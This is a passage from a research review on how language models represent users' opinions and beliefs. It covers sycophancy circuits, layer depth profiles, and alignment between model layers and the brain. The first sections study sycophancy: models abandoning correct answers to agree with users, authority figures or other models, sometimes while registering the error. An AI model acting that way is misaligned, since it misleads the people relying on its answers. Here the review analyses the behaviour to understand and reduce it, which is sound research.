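Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for an influence of the user's opinion in earlier layers that the logit lens would miss. They added a prompt with no opinion in which the right answer and a wrong one swap letters. For example, if helium is the right answer and moves from (D) to (B), the model's answer changes from D to B, as it does when a user argues for (B). A layer that matters only for the prompt with the opinion is probably processing the opinion, while one that matters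 for both prompts is probably retrieving an answer.

The researchers kept only science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly, both as written and with the answer letters swapped, but got wrong after the user stated an opinion. They then copied the last token's residual stream from the run with neither change into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. With swapped letters, the patch had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large one from layer 17. With an opinion, the effect began to rise at about layer 12. This suggests that the opinion starts to influence the last token before layer 17. Otherwise, a patch at layer 14 would have done nothing, because later layers would still have read the opinion from the user's sentence.

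Patching single heads revealed two groups:

| | Opinion heads | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | before 17 | 17 and later |
| Patching them matters | only when there is an opinion | with an opinion or swapped letters |
| Answer that probes decode without an opinion | neither, or only weakly | the right one |
| Answer that probes decode with an opinion | the user's | the user's |

Replacing the outputs of four opinion heads with their outputs from the plain run cut agreement from 100% to 13.5%. Agreement started at 100% because the researchers selected only cases where the model agreed with the user. In a separate test, switching off a single opinion head entirely raised accuracy on prompts with an opinion by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal is spread over more heads, and switching off one raised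 accuracy on prompts with an opinion by at most 16 and 18 points, respectively.

The patching result is stronger than the result from switching off early heads. Accuracy when the user stated an opinion started at zero, so almost any disturbance could have raised it a little. Switching off random early heads would show by how much.

The strongest heads can't just be copying an answer letter from the user's opinion. Eight of the top ten were also in the top ten for open-ended trivia questions, for opinions stated after the model had already answered, and for opinions that described the answer without using any of its words, such as "the lightest element" for hydrogen.

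### "Are you sure?"

When users expressed doubt without proposing another answer, only four of the ten strongest heads were the same as when they proposed one. Several of the heads that mattered only for this kind of pushback encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress it.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied such pushback in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 distinguished cases where the model gave in from cases where it didn't with 99.6% accuracy. The examples seem to include the model's reply, so the probe may partly have detected apologies. Steering was most effective in a small set of middle-layer heads. Steering these heads reduced the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama,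 but only from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma. The heads attended heavily to the user's expression of doubt. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) had already identified 64 heads that affect whether a model backs down, but it did not separate heads that carry the user's view from heads that retrieve an answer.

### Does the speaker's authority matter?

Users' claims of expertise hardly mattered in *When Truth Is Overridden*, but they mattered a lot for medical questions in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026). A wrong hint from a board-certified physician reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 15%, while the same hint from a first-year student reduced it far less.

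Grammatical person may explain the conflict. The medical hints had the form "A person who is {persona} thinks the answer is B", while the users in the other study described themselves. When that study put opinions in the third person, expertise did matter, with Llama agreeing with a beginner 24% of the time and with an expert 35%. Models may defer so readily to the person they are talking to that the person's expertise makes little difference.

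In the medical study, the logit lens showed the physician's answer overtaking the correct one at layer 17 in Llama, close to where Chen and colleagues found that retrieval begins. In Gemma-2-9B, the hinted answer never overtook the correct one when the speaker was less authoritative.

### Does the model lose the right answer?

Joswin and colleagues conclude that the physician's hint erases the right answer. They trained probes to read the right letter from prompts without hints. On questions where Gemma switched to the physician's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5% after layer 28, far below the 25% expected from guessing. But like some truth probes, these may only detect the answer the model is about to give, in this case the physician's. Checking whether the right answer survives in another form would require training probes on prompts with hints.

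Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that models register a user's error even when they agree with it. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the heads that respond most to whether a statement is true also respond most to whether a user's opinion is correct. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements stayed at about 70%. This is good evidence that this small model uses an error signal. The shared heads reduce agreement with wrong opinions, whereas opinion heads increase it. In models with 70 billion parameters, switching off the shared heads had no such clear effect, possibly because other heads serve the same function.

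### Pressure from other models

Kumarappan and Mujoo (*Not Just RLHF*, 2026) replaced the user's opinion with those of other AI models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions that it had answered correctly and confidently, along with arguments from three models for the same wrong answer. They counted Llama as giving in if its activation at layer 25 was closer to the average for the wrong letter than to the average for the right one.

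| Source of the wrong answer | Gives in | Layer where the wrong answer takes the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Three models with weak arguments, shown as output from a tool | 99.75% | 14 |
| Three models, shown as output from a tool | 98% | 16 |
| Three models, shown as Llama's own earlier messages | 98% | 17 |
| Three named models, quoted by the user | 76% | 17 |
| The user alone, very insistent | 44% | none |

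The wrong answer took the lead between layers 14 and 17 in the six conditions where Llama switched to it most often, and in none of the other six. If fewer than half of the answers change, the wrong answer will rarely lead on average at any layer, so this difference probably doesn't mean that weaker pressure acts at a different depth. On questions that require calculation, the user alone changed 65.5% of the answers, and the wrong answer took the lead at layer 16.

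Patching gave a similar range of layers. Restoring activations from the run without pressure had no effect at layers 10 to 12 and a clear effect at layer 14. From layer 18 onward, it recovered about 96% of the lost probability. Chen and colleagues saw an effect slightly earlier, perhaps because they measured logits, which can reveal changes too small to affect probabilities much.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can't be the main source of sycophancy, at least when the pressure comes from other models. Many researchers blame RLHF, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, but Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models, which haven't had this training, also give in to pressure. Across four model families and three kinds of pressure, the base model gave in at least as often as the chat model in 10 of 12 comparisons. In Qwen2.5-7B, chat training reduced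 how often the model gave in from 92% to 38% when the wrong answers appeared as the model's own messages.

Chat training seems to strengthen the opinion heads. Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten strongest in Llama's chat version were also among the ten strongest in its base version, but the chat version's top ten had more than twice as much effect on average. The retrieval heads hardly changed. These results are compatible with those from base models, because the comparison used only questions on which both versions changed their answer to match the user's opinion. It therefore measures how much of the shift each head accounts for, not how often the shift happens.

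### How the lean changes during written reasoning

In all of these experiments, the model answered immediately. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, let models reason in writing first, which usually made them less sycophantic. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly without seeing a user's opinion, it switched to the user's answer 38% of the time when it answered directly and 8% when it reasoned first. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, reasoning raised the rate from 8% to 17%.

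The researchers divided the reasoning of three small open models into ten equal parts. At each point and layer, they used the tuned lens to compute

lean = logit(answer without the opinion) − logit(user's answer)

so a negative value favors the user. Before the first written word, the lean was near zero in the early and middle layers, and the late layers already favored the user. Just instructing the model to reason step by step weakened this preference before it had written anything.

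The lean then changed as the model wrote. It moved from the user's side to the other side when reasoning corrected an answer, and the opposite way when reasoning led the model to give in. But the researchers had grouped the examples by the model's final answers with and without reasoning, so the lean was almost bound to start and end on those sides. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the prompt did determine the outcome, contrary to the researchers' conclusion that the input does not predetermine sycophancy. The result shows only that the lean before the first word does not reliably predict the final answer.

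In most cases where reasoning reversed the model's lean toward the user's opinion, the model never mentioned that opinion in the text.

### Is the opinion represented as a stance?

The model could represent the user's stance on each answer, or the user's opinion could change the model's answer without the model representing what the user thinks.

The later layers seem mostly to redirect attention from one answer option to another. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines persuasive passages that argue for a wrong option. In a Llama-3 model, a head in layer 17 copies whichever option it attends to. Restoring this head's whole output from a run without the passage raised the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points. Restoring only its attention pattern, and leaving the content it read as it was with the passage, raised it by 42 points. Earlier heads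 responded to key words in the passage and changed the vectors of the options, which drew this head to the wrong option.

The opinion heads come before this step, so they are the better candidate for representing a stance. To see what these heads carry, Chen and colleagues copied the heads' outputs into an unrelated trivia question. This raised the probability of the original user's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as copying the outputs of retrieval heads did. They infer that opinion heads carry a reference, something like "the answer the user named", which later heads resolve within the same prompt. Similarly, in stories about beliefs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct computes "second drink" before "coffee".

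The experiment can't fully establish this, because an opinion head could carry the meaning of "hydrogen" and later heads could match it to something in the prompt. That mechanism would also fail in a question that never mentions hydrogen.

Other results count against the idea that the model represents the user's stance. "I don't think that's right" opposes the model's answer, as "I believe the answer is (B)" does when the model's answer isn't (B), but the model relies on mostly different heads to respond to each. If it had one representation of what the user is for and against, we would expect more overlap. For the comparison with the base model, Chen and colleagues also replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)", which doesn't present the answer as anyone's opinion, and a set of early heads still carried the wrong answer.

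The opinion heads therefore probably hold a pointer to an answer that the text has put forward rather than a stance. Pandey also compared agreement with factual errors to agreement on contested claims, which have no factually right answer. Many of the same heads were involved in both, but the directions they wrote were nearly orthogonal, so even a stance found for contested claims might not explain agreement about facts. A better test would have users mention an option without endorsing it ("(B) is the longest option") or reject it by name ("It can't be (B)"). If the opinion heads responded to both as they do to "I believe the answer is (B)", they would be tracking which option was mentioned rather than what the user thinks.

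## Do different models show the same depth profile?

Different models seem to carry out the steps of a task in the same order, but not at the same relative depth. The task and the method usually affect the reported depth more than the model does. In Llama-3.1-8B alone, researchers report layers at relative depths from 0.13 to 0.94.

### One model, many depths

The table converts layers from the experiments described so far into relative depths. The layer totals count only transformer layers, not the initial step that turns tokens into vectors. Some researchers number the first layer 0 and others number it 1, so an entry can be off by one layer, or 0.03 in a model with 32 layers.

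| Model | Total layers | What was measured | Method | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30b | 60 | whether a character is mistaken | single units | peak at 19 | 0.32 |
| Falcon-40b | 60 | whether a character is mistaken | single units | peak at 25 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | what a character believes | probes on heads | best at 10 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | which drink to look up | patching | 34–52 | 0.43–0.65 |
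| Llama-3-70B | 80 | the word for that drink | patching | after 56 | above 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | whether a belief is outdated | patching heads | 29–35 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | retrieval of the answer | patching heads | 36–46 | 0.75–0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | truth of plain facts | probes on the stream | from 4 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | truth of plain and negated facts | probes on the stream | from about 16 | 0.50 |
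| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | supporting or refuting a claim, with and without a passage | angle between vectors | closest at 15 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 40 | the same | the same | closest at 15 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B | 36 | the same | the same | closest at 20–25 | 0.56–0.69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | competing answers | activations put into words | 54–73 | 0.68–0.91 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | competing answers | activations put into words | 46–60 | 0.74–0.97 |
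| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | party of a tweet's author | probes on the stream | plateau from 14 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | liberal or conservative text | probes on heads | best at 30 | 0.94 |
| Llama-2-7b | 32 | a politician's ideology | probes on heads | best at 15 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | a politician's ideology | probes on heads | best at 16 | 0.50 |
| Vicuna-7b | 32 | a politician's ideology | probes on heads | best at 24 | 0.75 |
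| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | effect of a user's opinion | patching | from 12 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | retrieval of the answer | patching | from 17 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | user's answer takes the lead | logit lens | 19 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | user's answer takes the lead | logit lens | 22 | 0.79 |

The Llama-3.1-8B rows all use the same model, so the differences among them can't come from the model, apart from any effect of using the base or the chat version. Some of these differences come from the task, such as whether the facts include negated ones. Others come from the method. Some rows give the layer where an effect starts, and others give the layer where it peaks, which will usually be later.

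To see which differences depend on the model, we need to compare rows in which the same researchers made the same measurement. The peaks for single units are 0.10 apart in the two models, and the windows for competing answers are about 0.06 apart. The ideology heads are further apart, but Vicuna's best head barely beat several others. In both comparisons between Llama and Qwen models, Qwen is later by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. That might be a trait of the Qwen family, although SmolLM3-3B, from another developer, is just as late as Qwen3-4B. The difference could also arise because the logit lens misses more in Qwen's middle layers than in Llama's.

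The order of the steps varies less. Wherever the table has rows for both selecting a stored item and retrieving it, selection comes first. Part of this agreement is unavoidable, since a model can't retrieve an item before it has selected one.

### What counts as a middle layer?

Batra and colleagues found the best layer for each of 617 combinations of model, dataset, task, probe and readout (the method of reducing a text's token vectors to a single vector). The best layer was in the last third of the model in 294 cases (48%), the first third in 183 (30%) and the middle third in 140 (23%).

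| Task | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a text | 42% | 10% | 48% |
| Classifying a pair of texts | 13% | 30% | 56% |
| Rating how similar two texts are | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33% | 34% | 32% |

An average could mislead in the first row, because the best layers for classifying a text are mostly near the two ends. Their average depth could fall in the middle third, where only 10% of them are. The even split for multiple-choice questions is what random variation would produce. The choice of layer hardly mattered on those questions, since the last layer scored only about 1.2 percentage points below the best one.

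These percentages are weak evidence about beliefs in chatbots. None of the 13 datasets tests beliefs or stances, the 25 models have only 66 to 581 million parameters, and many of the 617 cases differ only in the probe. Only 48 cases involve decoder-only models, the type that includes nearly all chatbots. Half of those 48 use a summary-token readout, although decoder-only models have no summary token. If the probe read the first token instead, the position of the "best" layer was noise, because each token in these models can draw only on earlier ones and the first token's vector therefore contained nothing about the rest of the text.

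The survey is still a good reason to distrust claims about "the middle layers" that don't specify the task, the readout and which layers count as the middle. Layer 10 of Mistral-7B and layer 19 of LLaMA-30b are both in the first third of their models, but researchers have described the peaks at both layers as in the middle.

### Size

Probes on Llama-2 showed that larger models represent beliefs more clearly, but there is little evidence that they do so at a different relative depth. The smaller models in which Jamali and colleagues found few responsive units also did no better than guessing on false-belief questions, so they may have had no belief information for the units to represent.

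Retrieval begins at layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and around layer 52 of 80 in Llama-3-70B, or relative depths of 0.53 and 0.65. If the earlier steps took a fixed number of layers, retrieval would begin near layer 17 in both. Relative depth is therefore the better way to compare the two models, though the comparison is rough and they were answering different kinds of question.

Size is also a poor guide to whether a model can do the task. Prakash et al. tested 15 models on their stories about bottles and cups. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 95% right when the story didn't mention who could see whom, and 72% when it did. Gemma-3-27B, nearly four times as large, got 53% and 39%. Prakash et al. studied the mechanism in the three models that scored above 80% on both versions. Models that fail the task may work differently inside, so the depths in the table may apply only to models that succeed.

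### Chat training and other fine-tuning

Chat training seems to change the location of the relevant components less than it changes accuracy. The base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B share most of their strongest opinion heads, whereas chat training raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the stories about who can see whom from 43% to 91%. Some of that gain may come from following instructions better, because the prompt includes an instruction to answer "unknown" when a character has no belief.

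Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, made a more controlled comparison. Their task has five rounds. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights to a user, who then reveals which one is best for them. The user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, which the model has to infer. An ideal assistant would do this with Bayes' rule:

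P(preferences | all choices) ∝ P(latest choice | flights offered, preferences) × P(preferences | earlier choices)

"Belief" here means the model's own probability distribution over what the user wants. The researchers compared three versions of Gemma-2-9B: the original, one trained to copy the ideal assistant's recommendations, and one trained on users' actual choices. The two trained versions had the same starting point, task and training procedure.

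At each layer, a probe tried to recover the probabilities that the ideal assistant would assign. The researchers scored it by its divergence from those probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match and a uniform guess gets about 0.66. Up to layer 15 of 42, the probes did no better than a uniform guess in any version of the model. Between layers 17 and 25, the divergence fell sharply in both trained versions, then stayed level until the last layer. In the original model, it stayed close to that of a uniform guess at every layer. The belief therefore appeared at the same depth under both kinds of training, but the probes read it more accurately in the version trained on the ideal assistant (best score 0.25) than in the one trained on users' choices (0.40).

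Probes could also read the model's recommendation starting in the middle layers, but only near the end of the prompt, and their accuracy kept improving up to the last layer. At that layer, a probe on the version trained on the ideal assistant matched that assistant's choice 87% of the time. One sentence in the paper's appendix describes the beliefs as decodable at all depths, but the paper's layer-by-layer results contradict this.

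Beliefs also became readable in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. However, replacing the belief changed recommendations as expected most often in Gemma, less often in Llama and hardly ever in Qwen. Models in which beliefs become readable at similar depths can therefore differ in how much they use those beliefs. The settings for this intervention seem to have been chosen for Gemma, so the true difference may be smaller.

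### Other architectures

Batra and colleagues found large differences between architectures. The median relative depth of the best layer was 0.17 in encoder-decoder models, which process input with one stack of layers and generate text with another. It was 0.54 in decoder-only models and 0.73 in encoders, which process text in both directions and don't generate it. But they tested the decoder-only models only on multiple-choice questions and the encoders only on the other tasks, so these medians don't isolate the effect of architecture.

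All the models in the table of relative depths are decoder-only transformers. Several results hold across model families. Researchers have found lookbacks in Llama and Qwen models, the router in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models, and opinion heads in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. DeepSeek-R1 differs partly from the usual design because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers send each token through only a few of many small feed-forward networks. Probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer, but that experiment didn't measure a character's belief.

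Other architectures may handle beliefs differently. In an encoder, the representation of the word "blue" in the story about Anna's cup can draw on the question that follows it, so the model could determine at that word whether the question is about her belief. A state-space model has no attention heads, so it can't look back at the word "coffee" once it reaches the question. It keeps a fixed-size summary that it updates with each token, and that summary would have to include the drink and who knows about it.

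### Can a belief be spread over several layers?

A depth profile tests one layer at a time, so it can miss information spread across several layers. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found information spread this way in a four-layer transformer. They trained small transformers on symbols generated by known random processes that move between hidden states. A "belief state" here is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, not a character's belief or a judgement about a statement.

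One of their examples is a process that repeatedly outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts watching partway through doesn't know which step comes next, so each has a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 1, it came from either the second step (1/3 × 1) or the random step (1/3 × 1/2). The random step therefore comes next with probability 2/3, and the step that outputs 0 comes next with probability 1/3.

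Two belief states can give the same prediction for the next symbol but not for later ones. After "01", the random step must come next. After "10", the next step is equally likely to be the one that outputs 0 or the one that outputs 1. The next symbol has a 50% chance of being 0 in both cases, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A good predictor has to distinguish the two cases somewhere, but its last layer doesn't have to, because it only predicts the next symbol.

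Shai and colleagues used linear regression to read the belief states from the trained networks. For a process whose belief states lead to different predictions for the next symbol, the regression worked on individual layers, including the last. The other process outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol. For this process, the regression did poorly on each layer alone but worked well on the activations of all layers joined into one vector.

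The joined vector gives the regression several times as many inputs, which improves any fit. The extra inputs probably don't fully explain the better fit, because it also improved as the network learned to predict better. These processes have only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, so it is unclear how often large language models spread information across layers in this way. Researchers could test this by comparing a probe on several layers with the best single-layer probe, using stories that neither probe has seen.

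The experiment with flights suggests that tokens can matter more than layers. The researchers replaced the model's belief with another and checked whether its recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. A model that never changed its recommendation would average 50% across these two kinds of case.

| Where the belief was replaced | Score |
|---|---|
| 8 layers, 4 tokens | 63% |
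| 1 layer, 32 tokens | 75% |
| 8 layers, 32 tokens | 86% |

These scores come from the 200 cases the researchers used to choose their settings, so they may be slightly high, but the gap between the first two rows is large. An intervention in a single layer can work fairly well if it covers enough of the text.

### Why might beliefs peak in the middle?

The first layers can't represent a belief that depends on several parts of a story, because each token's vector starts out with information about that token alone, and attention has to add information from the others. In the lookback account of Llama-3-70B, information moves between tokens three times, each time in a later layer. But three transfers need only a few layers, and the model doesn't finish them until around layer 56. The need for these transfers therefore explains why beliefs are missing from the first layers better than it explains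 why they take so long to appear.

The last layers have to turn the model's vector into a prediction of the next word, so they can drop information that doesn't affect that prediction. Shai and colleagues cite earlier work in which information about words further ahead was easiest to read in intermediate layers. But a model can also keep information it no longer uses. In Gemma-2-9B, the belief about a user's preferences stayed readable up to the last layer, even though replacing it in the upper layers no longer affected the recommendation.

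If this explanation is right, a belief should fade in the late layers only where the next word doesn't depend on it. After "Noor thinks the pitcher contains", her belief determines the next word, so it should remain readable through the last layer. After a complete statement about the pitcher, where Zhu and colleagues probed, the next word hardly depends on her belief, so it could fade in the late layers. Studies that probe different tokens could therefore get different late-layer results even if their models work the same way.

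## Does the order of layers match the order of processing in the brain?

The order of layers seems to match the order of processing in the brain only loosely. A model's middle layers usually predict brain activity better than its early or late ones, and several studies find that deeper layers correspond to later brain responses or to regions further from the senses. But in a study of listeners in three languages, every layer predicted activity in nearly the same regions. The evidence is weaker still for beliefs, since nobody seems to have tested whether the layers that represent a character's belief also best predict activity in the brain regions involved in thinking about beliefs.

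### Predicting a brain scan from a layer

Most comparisons use an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a language model's activations. A volunteer listens to a story in a scanner, and researchers run the language model on the transcript. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince*. The English audiobook lasts 94 minutes, and the scanner took one functional MRI (fMRI) image every two seconds. fMRI tracks blood oxygen, so the signal lags several seconds behind neural activity. Researchers correct for the lag when they match words to images.

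For each layer and brain region, they fit a ridge regression by choosing weights w that minimize

Σ (y − w · x)² + λ|w|²

The sum is over all images, y is the region's activity in an image, x is the layer's activation for the words heard shortly before, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Yang and colleagues needed the penalty because they had to fit 768 weights for each layer of their main model from about 2,500 noisy images. They fitted the weights on eight of the recordings' nine parts, predicted the region's activity during the ninth, and repeated this with each part as the test. The brain score is the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

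Brain scores are often very low. The best-predicted brain network in this study averaged only 0.038, so the model explained about 0.14% of the variation in the signal. Much of the rest is noise that no model could predict. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated the predictable part from a story that three people heard ten times. Their encoding models captured a median of 18% to 29% of that part, depending on the person.

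A high brain score doesn't show that the model and the brain compute anything in the same way. Yang and colleagues' highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, the first part of the cortex to process sound, although their models only read text. The regression may have tracked how many words the narrator spoke during each brain image. Scores also depend on the size of the activation vectors. *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a 2025 review by López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, describes work by Lin and colleagues that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. With that control, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

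### What would a match look like?

The primary auditory cortex responds to sound first. Nearby areas of the temporal lobe then process speech and words, and association areas such as the angular gyrus and the medial prefrontal cortex combine information over sentences or longer parts of a story. Neuroscientists call this order a processing hierarchy. If a model's layers follow the same order, the layer that best predicts activity in association areas should be deeper than the one that best predicts activity in auditory areas. Deeper layers should also best predict later brain responses to each word.

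Yang and colleagues list several studies that support the prediction about regions. In 2021, Antonello and colleagues found that earlier representations in language models aligned more with the auditory cortex and later ones with areas that process meaning. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues found that intermediate layers of BERT, an early transformer, best predicted activity in the primary auditory cortex, while deeper layers best predicted activity in the angular gyrus and parts of the frontal cortex. Mischler and colleagues, also in 2024, related the layers to each region's distance from the sensory areas. These studies defined the hierarchy differently, which makes their agreement less impressive.

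The prediction about timing also has support. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, report that the order of a model's layers corresponds to the order of the brain's responses. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, report a similar correspondence when people listen to natural speech, for both transformers and state-space models. Better performance came with a closer match in timing when they gave models more context, but not when they compared models of different sizes.

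A model's last layers partly represent the next word, which a listener hears a fraction of a second later. Late layers could therefore predict later brain activity even if the brain doesn't process the current word in the same order as the model. Adding the next word's vector to the regression would show how much of this match in timing remains.

### Why do middle layers predict the brain best?

Several teams, including Caucheteux and King (2022), found that intermediate layers predict brain activity better than early or late ones. López-Cardona and colleagues looked for this pattern in 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025, 22 of which used encoding models. They conclude that the studies support the pattern, but they assessed the evidence qualitatively, without pooling the numbers.

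This finding alone isn't evidence that the two orders match. If layer 16 of a 32-layer model predicted every brain region best, the model would have one stage that resembles the brain, not a sequence of stages.

Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Intermediate Layers of LLMs Align Best With the Brain*, tested how the middle layers' advantage depends on the amount of context. They used brain recordings from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time. They gave five models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, between 1 and 640 words of the text at a time. The middle layers predicted brain activity best whenever the models got more than one word, and their predictions kept improving as the context grew.

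The researchers then fitted one regression to activations from 5 words of context, another to activations from 640 words, and a third to both. The contribution of the long context alone is

unique(long) = R²(both) − R²(short)

where R² is the share of variation in brain activity that a regression explains. The contribution of the short context alone follows from swapping the two. As a share of what the regressions explained, the long context's own contribution was highest in the middle layers, and the short context's was highest in the late layers. Proietti and colleagues infer that late layers lose local detail when they receive a long text, while middle layers combine local detail with the wider context. This would fit the idea that a model's last layers drop what they don't need for predicting the next word.

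However, the late layers' reliance on the short context was clearest in regions that combine information over long periods, such as the angular gyrus. If layers and brain regions followed the same order, we might expect the late layers' long-context information to be especially useful there. Proietti and colleagues suggest that these regions also preserve local detail.

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) gives a different explanation for the middle layers' advantage. It split activations into features and found that features related to meaning accounted for most of the alignment with the brain. Both explanations could be right, since a word's meaning often depends on its context.

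*What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) also found that brain scores peaked at intermediate layers in three models, for both speaking and listening. But when participants listened, the scores in the primary auditory cortex rose again near the output layers. If the order of layers simply matched the order of processing in the brain, these scores should have fallen there, because the output layers are furthest from the input and the primary auditory cortex is the first cortical stage of hearing.

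Proietti and colleagues' comparison of architectures is another reason not to treat brain scores as evidence about mechanisms. They tested three transformers, a state-space model and a hybrid of the two designs, and found no significant differences in average brain score between the designs. A state-space model can't look back at the word "coffee" as Llama does in the stories about Carla's cup. If it predicts brain activity about as well as a transformer, we can't use brain scores to determine whether people do anything like a lookback. But the study had only one state-space model and eight readers, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

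### The Little Prince in three languages

Yang and colleagues tested for a match across the whole brain, which they divided into 416 regions. They used brain recordings from 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers. Their main model was a multilingual version of BERT with 12 layers.

The layers made very similar predictions. For most pairs of layers, few regions had significantly different brain scores. The default mode network, which includes many association areas, had higher scores than the visual and sensorimotor networks, and this ranking was nearly the same at every layer. The best layer for each region didn't progress from early layers in sensory areas to late layers in association areas, and the pattern differed between languages. The activations themselves changed from layer to layer, so the scores aren't similar because the layers are nearly identical.

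For English, the researchers also tested two models that read only from left to right, as current chatbots do. GPT-2's layers differed about as little as BERT's. Mistral-7B's layers differed more, but only in some regions, and they didn't follow the brain's hierarchy either.

The researchers also compared BERT's last layer with FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, so "bat" has the same vector in a story about baseball as in one about caves. FastText's brain scores were as high as BERT's or slightly higher in all three languages.

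Context may still matter to the brain, since FastText and BERT differ in their training as well as in their use of context. Yang and colleagues also compared BERT's last layer with BERT's own input vectors, which ignore context too. In 46 regions, the last layer explained some variation that the input vectors didn't, while the input vectors added nothing to the last layer in any region. But those 46 regions weren't concentrated in the areas that neuroscientists associate with context.

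The experiment may have put the deeper layers at a disadvantage. The researchers gave BERT one sentence at a time, averaging 15 words, whereas the middle layers in Proietti and colleagues' study kept improving up to 640 words. A layer that receives only one sentence can't show the benefit of combining information over a whole story. BERT also uses words later in the sentence, which the listener hasn't heard yet. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI is slow and could blur differences that faster recordings would detect.

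Some of their evidence is also less direct than it seems. The correlations they report between languages, only 0.001 to 0.022, compare how stable each region's best layer was when they resampled the participants, not which layer was best. They also describe the scores as U-shaped over depth but say the middle layers performed better, so the curve was presumably an upside-down U.

Even so, this is good evidence against a simple match between layers and regions. If a match existed and were easy to detect, a study of 112 people should have found at least some consistent progression. The proposed explanation, that much of the information relevant to the brain stays in the model from layer to layer, is plausible and fits the design of the residual stream.

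### A hierarchy inside each layer

Each layer performs several steps, but all these studies treat it as a single stage. *The Mind's Transformer* (Chen and Sivakumar, 2026) examined 13 intermediate states within each layer of 21 models, from the first normalization of the input through attention to the feed-forward network. Early attention states aligned with sensory areas of the brain, and later feed-forward states with association areas. If the same sequence occurs in every layer, a model with 32 layers goes through it 32 times, which is hard to reconcile with a single progression from the first layer to the last.

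Their results also suggest that the usual choice of activations may be a poor one. More than 90% of the measured points in sensory and language regions were better explained by some other state than by the hidden state researchers normally use. That share is close to what chance would produce. If the hidden state is one of the 13 and all 13 were equally good, a different state would be best at about 12 of every 13 points, or 92%. Chance would not explain, however, why different states do best in different regions.

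Rotary positional embeddings rotate the query vectors in attention heads by an angle that depends on the token's position. Rotated queries were the best predictors for 74% of the auditory cortex, compared with 8% for unrotated ones. Chen and Sivakumar call this neurobiological validation of the technique. But the rotation adds information about position, so rotated queries may predict better partly because they reflect the timing of the words, rather than anything else the auditory cortex computes.

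### Forty-nine neurons and Tom's jar

The best-known comparison for beliefs builds on *Single-neuronal predictions of others’ beliefs in humans* (2021), in which Jamali, Grannan and colleagues recorded 212 individual neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area of the frontal lobes, while 11 people listened to short stories. In one story, the participant and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and the participant moves the jar to a cupboard. The participant then hears the question "Where does Tom think the jar is?"

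Activity during the question distinguished false beliefs from true ones in 49 neurons, or 23%. About five would pass the researchers' threshold by chance. Together, the 49 neurons' activity predicted whether the belief was true with 78% accuracy. On matched sets of trials, prediction accuracy was 72% when the participant answered correctly and 56% when they didn't, so the neurons' activity was related to performance.

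The researchers also tested several other explanations:

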